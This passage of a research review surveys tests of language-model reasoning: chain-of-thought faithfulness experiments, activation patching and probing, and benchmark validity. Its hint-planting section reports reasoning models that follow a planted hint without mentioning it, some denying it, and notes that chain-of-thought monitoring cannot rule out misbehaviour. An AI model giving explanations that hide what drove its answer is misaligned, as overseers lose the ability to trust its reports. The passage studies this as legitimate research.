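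Some researchers have responded with larger or more realistic tests. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and found similar trends. In their first study, Lake and Baroni taught an English-to-French translation network the invented word "daxy" through the sentence "I am daxy". The network then correctly translated only one of eight other short sentences with "daxy", but all eight with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in its training data. These tests make it less likely that the failures come only from SCAN's artificial commands or from tiny networks. They do not cover models trained on data nearly as large or varied as that used for the best commercial models.

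Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setup differs from practice, but they consider a solid understanding of an artificial case more valuable than claims about realistic cases that rest on poorly controlled data. This is a good reason to run such experiments, but we still don't know which of their results hold for larger models.

It is safer to generalize from positive results than from negative ones. A single systematic network of any size refutes the claim that no standard network can be systematic. A failure shows only that the network's particular training did not produce the ability. Different training has sometimes reversed the result, as it did for the "jump" test.

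The experiments also suggest a check that works on models of any size. Most generated benchmarks use a single program to write their problems, so a model could do well by exploiting regularities in the output, as BERT did with the number of rules. An experimenter can write a second program that generates the same kind of problem differently and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A large difference would suggest a shortcut, if both sets are equally hard for a solver that uses a correct method.

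## Interventions on the written chain of thought

The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained sometimes wrote correct steps followed by a wrong answer, or wrong steps followed by a correct one. A chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, since the best-known training methods for reasoning models reward correct final answers whether or not the steps are sound. Researchers call the text faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer, and valid if its steps follow from the problem. For example, a student who copies an answer and then writes a correct proof has written a valid but unfaithful text.

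### Reading the text

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 28 kinds of mental operation in 192,212 chains of thought, often called traces. To compare models with people, they wrote 30 problems that need no expertise. People thought aloud while solving them, producing 1,346 transcripts, and 15 models each solved all 30, producing 450 traces. GPT-4.1 scored each operation from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

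| | Before correct answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence, people | 1.81 | 1.02 |
| Logical coherence, models | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking of steps, people | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Checking of steps, models | 0.79 | 0.21 |

People's correct attempts scored 77% higher on coherence than their wrong ones. For models, the difference was 0.18 points, less than a quarter of the human difference. Li and colleagues suggest that language models write locally consistent text by default, even when the reasoning behind it fails. A coherent trace is then weak evidence that the model reasoned well, because it is nearly as likely before a wrong answer as before a right one.

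The comparison between people and models is less reliable than it looks from these figures. The people spoke and the models wrote, and GPT-4.1 may rate polished writing as more coherent than transcribed speech. The models' scores were also so close to the maximum of 2 that they had little room to differ.

Checking separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones much better than coherence did. But models also checked less on open-ended problems, so part of this difference may come from the type of problem.

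### Cutting and corrupting the text

The standard set of interventions comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences, so the results are dated, but researchers still use the methods.

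The first test was to cut the chain of thought short and ask the model to answer immediately. If the answer stays the same no matter how early the text is cut, the model probably reached it before writing the reasoning. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

The second test was to insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the altered sentence.

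An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so a model could have corrected the mistake. This test would count such a model as ignoring its written reasoning, although correcting the mistake is better evidence of reasoning than following it. An experimenter can read what the model writes after the mistake to tell whether it corrected the mistake or ignored its written reasoning. Some of the inserted mistakes may also have been harmless, since Lanham and colleagues judged only that at least 80% were plausible.

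Two further tests looked for ways in which the text might help without its content mattering:

- Filler: the researchers replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots, which give the model extra forward passes but no written steps. Accuracy did not improve on any set of questions. However, nobody had trained the model to make use of dots, so another model might do better.
- Paraphrase: a second model reworded the start of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the choice of words.

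Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, a chain of thought changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the answer changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A model that can already do a sum without writing out the steps depends little on them, so a low score on these tests may indicate greater ability.

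### Finding the sentences that matter

Cutting the text after each sentence also roughly shows where the answer is determined. On the algebra problems, the model rarely gave its eventual answer when the text was cut before the last two sentences. But those sentences almost always stated the answer, and a model that only copies "the correct answer is D" will depend on that sentence too. Dependence on an earlier step, such as the multiplication of 24% by 30%, is better evidence that the written steps contributed to the answer.

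Removing one sentence at a time can miss cases where the effect of one sentence depends on whether another is present. Suppose a trace states the result 7.2% twice, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time if it sees either statement and 20% of the time if it sees neither. Deleting either statement alone leaves accuracy at 90%, so neither seems to matter. A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added. Whichever statement is added first raises accuracy by 70 percentage points and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of 35. According to Lanham and colleagues, a 2023 analysis by Gao used Shapley values and found that some tokens in a chain of thought matter much more than others.

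Deleting a sentence also doesn't stop the model from working out the missing step again. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Tutek and colleagues address this by changing the model's parameters to remove the information in a particular step, then measuring the effect on its answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that early errors in a trace typically carry through to the end, which suggests that later steps depend on earlier ones. But all 601 traces in its analysis ended in wrong answers, which would exclude any in which the model recovered from an early error. Inserting errors into traces is therefore a better test of this dependence.

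### Planting a hint

Another approach is to add something to the question that should affect the answer, then see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put examples in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. Lanham and colleagues recount that the model's answers followed this bias, but that it gave other reasons in its explanations.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square as the hint. The prompt began with easy questions that had a square beside each correct option, then asked a harder question with a square beside an option that might be wrong. When a model switched to the marked option, the researchers checked whether its text mentioned the square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, mentioned it 3% of the time. The rates for three reasoning models were 17% (Qwen), 25% (DeepSeek) and 35% (Gemini).

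Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, they typically disclosed it less than 20% of the time, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers increased disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour but cannot rule it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some models deny having seen a hint that demonstrably changed their answers.

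Disclosure also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, possibly because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and so gives the model something to comment on. The model might have reached the answer in a helpful hint anyway, so not mentioning that hint is less clearly unfaithful.

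Some switches to a hinted answer may also be random, like many of the changed answers in Jiang and Zhai's test. A faithful chain of thought would not cite the hint as the reason for a random switch. Repeating the questions without the hint would show how common random switches are.

### Training on the wrong steps

If written steps help because of what they state, a model trained on irrelevant steps should do badly. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by the steps of A*, a standard search method, and then the correct path. For a second network, they replaced each maze's search steps with those from a different maze. A program checked the paths and steps that the networks wrote for new mazes.

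| Training text | Correct paths | Correct paths with valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Matching steps and path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped steps and path | 83.3% | 0% |

None of the second network's traces was valid, so it can't have found its paths by following its written steps. Yet training with steps of some kind helped a great deal. Writing steps may give the network time for computation that it doesn't write out, though the experiment does not show this.

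Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the steps more valid. For a network trained with matching steps on cave-like mazes, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that had valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried a similar swap with computer-generated arithmetic stories. They trained small models on problems of up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones. They also scrambled the words and numbers in the opening sentences of some training traces and left the rest intact.

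| Training text | Correct, up to 15 operations | Correct, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Steps from another problem | 81.7% | 17.4% |
| No steps | 87.6% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15% on these problems, so the last two models had almost no success with 23 operations. Training on steps from other problems did not help here, although it had helped with mazes, and the reason is unclear. The model trained on these steps still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, so it could do short calculations without valid written steps.

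None of the traces from the models trained on scrambled text passed the checking program. But the scrambled sentences still contained the right names and numbers, and most of the remaining text was readable. The result shows that a trace can be useful without being fully valid. The content still mattered on problems with 23 operations, where valid steps produced more than three times as many correct answers as steps from another problem.

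Even the model trained only on valid steps sometimes wrote invalid ones. With 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace, and with 23 operations, 31.6% did. Some of these traces may contain only harmless errors, because the check rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the right one has the same value, and a later multiplication by zero can cancel an earlier mistake.

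Models trained on these stories calculate only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces contained no unnecessary steps either. When they kept a story the same but asked about a different quantity, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of the extra steps were part of solving the original question, so the model had partly learned a routine. But more than 96% of its correct solutions still had none, which suggests that it usually selected what the new question required.

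Puduppully and colleagues stress that these models are far smaller than commercial ones. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports similar mismatches in existing language models fine-tuned to answer questions. On one dataset, about 72% of responses combined a correct answer with an incorrect trace.

### Unfaithful text and absent reasoning

A model may have reasoned even if its chain of thought is unfaithful. Whether the text describes the model's process and whether that process was reasoning are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible.

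| | The model reasoned about the problem | The model used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful text | It multiplies 24% by 30% in writing and uses the result | It writes that it chose the option with the black square |
| Unfaithful text | It works out the answer in its head, then writes a different derivation | It follows the black square but writes an argument about the subject |

Interventions on the text can help to place a model in one row or the other. Choosing the column usually requires testing how the answers change with the problem. For example, the maze network with swapped steps solved 85.0% of mazes from a second generator, but only 0.2% of the cave-like ones. These scores show that its method worked beyond the mazes it was trained on, but not very far beyond them. An experimenter could not have learned either fact from its written steps.

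Developers can also train a model to disclose shortcuts more often. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models learned arithmetic from problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time, so copying it would score about 75%. Four changes to training made models mention the hint much more often, and the paper reports that their answers also came to depend more on the written steps. Accuracy levelled off near 75% under ordinary training and most of the changes, so it cannot be used to tell whether the models got better at arithmetic.

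Accuracy on problems with wrong hints distinguishes a model that copies the hint from one that solves three quarters of the problems by itself, which overall accuracy cannot do. The model that copies will get nearly all of these problems wrong, while the other should still get about three quarters right.

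## Interventions inside the network

A chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, because much of the computation happens inside the network before each token appears. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can examine this computation directly and change it partway through.

### Activations

The network turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from these lists and adds them to the old ones, and the program computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's list. Researchers call the numbers in these lists activations. They change with every prompt, while the parameters stay the same once training ends.

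Attention heads and neurons do most of the network's computation. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Neurons, small units that each compute a single number, process the information within one list. Researchers can seldom say what a single neuron stands for, because the network spreads most concepts over many neurons and uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts.

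### What a probe can find

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues trained probes on the open-weight model Llama3-8B as it solved problems such as "226 − 68 =". Probes are small programs that read information from a network's activations. They could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from about halfway through the layers, so the model probably works out the answer in the second half of its layers.

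A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which carry information that plays no role in how the pond works. The probe may also do some of the computation itself. If the activations hold the numbers 2 and 3 separately, a powerful probe can learn to add them and output 5, even if the network never computes 5.

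Experiments with the board game Othello show the difference between a network containing information and using it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, then used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to describe a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. According to Millière and Buckner, another team later found that deeper networks used such a representation to choose moves, while shallow ones did not.

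### Removing and copying activations

The simplest way to test whether a network uses a component is ablation. The researcher sets the component's activations to zero, or to their average over many prompts, and checks whether accuracy falls. If it does, the component matters, but ablation doesn't show whether it holds the answer or only keeps other components working normally.

Patching is more specific because it replaces an activation with one from another run. In Millière and Buckner's example, it takes three steps:

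1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. The model outputs "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". The model outputs "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the France prompt.

If a researcher copies a component's activation from a prompt about the capital of France into a run about another country's capital, and the model then outputs "Paris", that component carries information about the country or its capital, and the model uses it to answer. The researcher can repeat this for every component to find the circuit, which is the set of connected components that produces the answer.

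### Swapping a partial sum

An interchange intervention is a patching experiment that tests whether a network uses a stated algorithm. Suppose a network adds three single-digit numbers correctly, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The researcher has found an activation that seems to hold the sum of the first two.

1. Run the network on 6 + 5 + 1 and save that activation. On the hypothesis, it holds 11.
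2. Run the network on 2 + 3 + 4. The activation should now hold 5, and the network outputs 9.
3. Run 2 + 3 + 4 again, but replace the activation with the saved one. The network should now add 4 to 11 and output 15.

The number 15 is not the right answer to either problem, so the network is very unlikely to have produced it by recalling the answer to one of them. Other hypotheses about the activation predict different outputs.

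| What the copied activation holds | Output for 2 + 3 + 4 after the swap |
|---|---|
| The first partial sum, 11 | 11 + 4 = 15 |
| The sum of the last two numbers, 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The final total, 12 | 12 |
| Only the first number, 6 | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

One swap could give 15 by accident, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of problems. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of outputs that match the prediction. If every possible swap gives the predicted output, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. In large models, researchers usually accept an approximate match.

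In this example, even a perfect score could mean either that the activation holds the sum of 6 and 5 or that it holds the two numbers separately for a later layer to add. Both would lead to 15. The researcher could tell the two cases apart by checking whether 6 + 5 and 7 + 4 produce nearly the same activation, as they should if it holds only the sum.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues used patching and ablation to study how four open-weight models do arithmetic in a single forward pass. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the neuron layers. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. In the circuit's later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

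Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by rules of this kind.

Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, a second boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the right answer, is boosted by all three. The last two neurons are invented, but Nikankin and colleagues think the model works this way, and they call the method a "bag of heuristics".

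They tested the idea by removing all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted those neurons' rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. The drop was partial, as expected if several rules support each answer. Removing neurons chosen to match a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply to it.

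The model uses neither a table of answers nor the procedure taught in school. There are about 500,000 additions of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, too many for each to have its own important neuron. The model also made errors that a reliable procedure would not. It made them because the applicable rules gave the right answer too little support, not because too few rules applied. On average, slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right.

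Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so they may have missed others. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that receives each digit separately could more easily learn to add column by column.

Other networks do learn a single general method. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial). The network turned each number into a rotation, combined the two rotations and read off the result. It memorised its training examples first and developed the rotation method later, much like the networks of Wang and colleagues. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues examined an open model at several stages of training and found that it already relied mainly on the heuristics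 at the earliest stage they tested.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model may answer a question that combines two facts either by finding the intermediate fact or by using a memorised direct link. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. The model was asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" without writing any steps.

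Since single neurons are hard to interpret, researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate Haiku's neurons. It has 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. By tracing how the features affected each other, the researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features for Austin. A shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin operated alongside this route.

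They then intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it output something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model with only a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not have changed its answer this way.

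The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use the two-step route, but not that it usually answers such questions this way. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish cases where it worked. They say that even in those cases they have captured only a small part of what the model does.

### Rules about arbitrary words

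Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to the symbols of Fodor and Pylyshyn. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random words, then asked it to complete a third. In an ABA pattern the last word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Because the words are random, associations between them don't help. The model got 95% right.

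For their main test, they built pairs of prompts like this:

| Pattern | Examples | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup tree cup, lamp fox lamp | rope sun … | rope |
| ABB | tree cup cup, fox lamp lamp | sun rope … | rope |

The correct answer to both prompts is "rope". If an activation from the ABB prompt holds that word, copying it into the ABA prompt should not change the model's answer. If the activation holds the abstract instruction to repeat the second word, the answer should shift towards "sun", which is wrong for both prompts.

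Copying the outputs of certain attention heads did move the model towards "sun". Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of head that work in sequence:

- Heads in the early layers mark each word as an A or a B, according to which words in the example match.
- Heads in the middle layers use the marks in the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- Heads in the later layers find the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

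When the researchers removed the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. The test used only 20 prompts, but the difference was large.

The symbols were not perfectly abstract, because the first two kinds of head kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain content effects, such as those Lampinen and colleagues found in models' logical errors. The imperfect abstraction also fits the view that systematicity comes in degrees.

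Two networks can score equally well on a task like this even if only one has such a mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, any word could be an A or a B. In others, half the words were always A and half were always B, so a network could tell the rule from the words it saw.

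Both kinds of network scored nearly 100% on new problems of the kind they had trained on. Li and Webb then shifted the activation at the last word of the example from its average for one rule to its average for the other. This changed the answer to the one the other rule gives in 98% of cases when the words had been free to take either role, but in almost none when their roles had been fixed.

A failed switch might mean only that the researchers edited the wrong activation, so it is useful to check behaviour too. Li and Webb did this by reversing the word roles that had been fixed in training. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained on fixed roles failed this test and those trained on free roles passed. With larger vocabularies, networks passed even if every role had been fixed in training. Varied data seems to help networks learn the general method. Architecture mattered less, since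 a simple network with no attention heads also switched its answers in every case.

### The same component in different problems

These methods can test the four criteria by examining the model's components. If a model has a general way of working out who stands in front of whom, the components that handle "Amy is in front of Bob" should also handle "the flid is heavier than the gop" and "Bob is behind Amy", even when the question adds a second task, such as swapping two people. A researcher could find the components using one wording and then patch them in prompts that use another. If this had no effect, the model might be solving the two versions by separate methods, even if it got both right.

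Some evidence suggests that models reuse internal components. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same heads handled whatever words the researchers picked. Lindsey and colleagues moved the California features from a question about Oakland to one about Dallas, and reported cases where the same addition circuit serves different contexts. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the same study found Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which newer generations of models shared more neurons between languages, and disabling the shared neurons did disproportionate harm.

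But reuse is often incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for one arithmetic operation were important only for that operation. Wang and colleagues' networks had to store a second copy of a fact in their upper layers before they could use it as the second step of an inference. The lack of a shared component explains this failure of compositionality, which behavioural tests alone could only detect.

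Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, tried to turn this idea into a score. Each of their tasks depends on one relation between words. For example, a model should complete "A laser is a … which creates coherent light" by using the relation between a thing and its category. The researchers used probes to find how the older models BERT and RoBERTa represent 14 such relations, then altered the representation of one relation at a time. A competent model should change its answer when they alter the relation the task depends on, and keep it when they alter any of the other 13.

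BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate, at 31.0% and 30.9%, but BERT scored 0.381 for competence and RoBERTa 0.334. A model that changed its answer after every alteration would score 1/14, or about 0.07. If the score gives equal weight to all 14 alterations, as this baseline suggests, a model that never changed its answer would score 13/14, or about 0.93, without using the relevant relation. It would be safer to report results for relevant and irrelevant alterations separately, for the same reason that behavioural tests need both kinds of change. Altering one relation may also damage the representation of another, which would make a model look less competent than it is.

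In all of these experiments, the model answers without a chain of thought. A reasoning model passes many of its intermediate results through the text it writes, so a researcher would have to trace how the model produces each step and how later passes use that step. The circuits that Haiku and the Llama models use for quick answers may be only a small part of how a reasoning model solves a long problem.

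### Mappings that do the work themselves

In practice, the partial sum in the three-number example would rarely be stored in a single activation. Researchers look for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, then make the swap through that mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

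In the three-number example, suppose the activations still contain the numbers 2, 3 and 4, but the network never adds the first two. A powerful mapping can make the swap succeed anyway. It can read out all three numbers, add 2 and 3 itself, replace the resulting 5 with 11, and then choose activations that make the network output 15.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose parameters were random. Using complicated mappings, they matched these untrained models perfectly to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task.

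The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, to which the proof does not apply. These can pick out directions in the activations but cannot perform complicated calculations. The restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some small networks do not. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it to produce its output.

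Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network with random parameters. If the mapping works equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler mappings were enough to reach a perfect match as training went on, which suggests that the complexity of the mapping is itself informative. Researchers who report high interchange accuracy should therefore state what kind of mapping they used and how well it did on an untrained network.

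### Pathways that are normally idle

Another objection is that patching can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. The new activation might then affect the output through connections that are normally inactive. The answer would change as predicted, but the researcher would have found a way to control it without learning how the model normally produces it.

Some of the experiments on Haiku are open to this objection. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which probably never happens in normal use. When they replaced Texas with something other than an American state, they sometimes had to strengthen the new features before the answer changed.

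Ablation can partly check whether a model normally uses the components being patched. Removing the heads that Yang and colleagues patched stopped the model from completing the patterns, whereas removing idle heads should have done little harm. Another check is to make the same change at different positions. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words such as "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line. Replacing them there changed the word that ended the second line, but the same change at other positions had no effect. If the intervention only forced a word into the output, it should have worked at more than one position.

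### When heuristics are enough

Finding heuristics inside a network may not show that it lacks a capability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model whose heuristics gave the right answer to every addition up to 1,000 would be able to add numbers in that range, even though people add differently.

The mechanism still helps predict what happens outside that range. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 doesn't help add twenty-digit numbers, whereas the school method works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues think it unlikely that any set of heuristics could cover all possible sums. If so, a model that relies on them in a single pass has a limited ability to add, and knowing the heuristics would help a researcher choose the problems most likely to expose those limits.

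The school method of addition also relies on memorised facts, such as 7 + 8 = 15, and combines them using a general rule for carrying. A model that writes out a long addition column by column could similarly use heuristics for each small sum and the written procedure to combine them. Its neurons might look the same as those of a model that can only add small numbers, so a researcher who examined only single steps could miss the general method.

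## Evidence from benchmark scores and models in use

Most people who have to judge a model rely on benchmark scores and on what the model has achieved in practice. They will never edit its activations or reword its test questions, so the right answers they see may still come from shortcuts. How much they can infer from a score depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

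### Kinds of validity

Psychologists developed ways to assess construct validity because they study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of construct validity. The table applies six of them to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that its designers recommend for probing informal reasoning.

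| Kind of validity | Question | For GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a test of reasoning? | Yes, because the problems take several steps |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of reasoning? | Only some, because it has no proofs or logic puzzles |
| Ecological | Does it resemble real use? | Only partly, because real problems seldom come with exactly the numbers needed |
| Predictive | Do scores forecast later performance? | Do high scorers make fewer mistakes with, say, invoices? |
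| Convergent | Do scores rise and fall with scores on similar tests? | Do high scorers also do well on logic puzzles? |
| Discriminant | Are scores unrelated to tests of other things? | Do scores depend little on general knowledge? |

A benchmark can be valid for people but not for models. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself, so the same score can mean different things for different test takers. A child who solves a GSM8K problem has probably not read thousands of similar problems with solutions, but a model may have.

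Lin also describes a causal theory of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. Correlations between scores can make this more or less plausible, but establishing it requires evidence about how the test-taker produces its answers. Interventions on written reasoning and on activations are meant to provide that evidence.

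### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how many benchmark designers consider validity. They searched 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each, covering its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

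| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compare it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Report uncertainty or use a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. This matters especially for the 18.5% of benchmarks meant to measure reasoning, because researchers define reasoning so differently.

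These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the best known.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
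2. Measure only that ability. If models must answer in a strict format, test separately whether they can produce it.
3. Choose representative questions. The AIME competition forbids calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers and do not show how a model copes with awkward ones.
4. If the questions come from an older test, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the two.
5. Check for contamination, and keep some questions secret.
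6. Report the uncertainty in the scores.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether they come from a lack of the target ability or from something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

To apply the second recommendation, Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer GSM8K and its variants with an expression, so that weak arithmetic doesn't lower their scores. For the phone call in *GSM-Symbolic*, a model could write 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50, and the scoring program would do the calculation. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably inflated its scores, and they are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning.

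Their advice doesn't avoid manipulation entirely. Under the third heading they also recommend including reworded questions, because models are sensitive to wording.

### Separating ability from size

Convergent and discriminant validity depend on correlations, which are hard to interpret for language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Suppose scores on a logic test and a trivia test have a correlation of 0.9 across models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. If the correlation almost disappears among models of the same size, it mostly reflected size and is weak evidence that the tests measure the same ability.

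Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate language models' abilities from their benchmark scores by combining a method from psychology with one from computer science. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. These methods don't account for a language model's size, so the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which summarize a model's known scores in a few numbers and use those to predict its other scores. These laws don't account for measurement error, so the quirks of particular tests get counted as part of the ability.

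Kearns's structured capabilities model has two stages. In simplified form, with one ability:

ability = effect of size + other differences between models

score = (weight of the ability in this test × ability) + measurement error

If one of two models with the same number of parameters does better on many tests, the difference goes into the second term of the first equation. If it does better on only one test, most of the difference goes into measurement error.

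Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. On measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, it described the scores better than a latent factor model, and it no longer produced a dominant factor that tracked the size of the language models. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws. That is a kind of predictive validity, but for other benchmarks rather than real use.

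Kearns argues that many imperfect tests should together give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. This holds when errors differ from test to test, because they tend to cancel, but not when they are in the same direction. If contamination adds five points to a model's score on each of ten tests, the average is also five points too high. A shortcut that works on many tests would similarly look like an ability. The method also requires each model's size, which most commercial developers no longer publish.

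### Faulty questions and memorised answers

Some measurement error comes from mistakes in the questions. Nwadike and colleagues cite several audits in which researchers checked benchmarks item by item and found ambiguous wording and wrong official answers. Correcting these mistakes can change models' scores and even their ranking.

Faulty questions usually lower the score of a model that reasons well, and contamination raises the score of one that doesn't, so a benchmark can rank the worse reasoner higher. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 95%, while a model that has memorised the official answers scores 100%.

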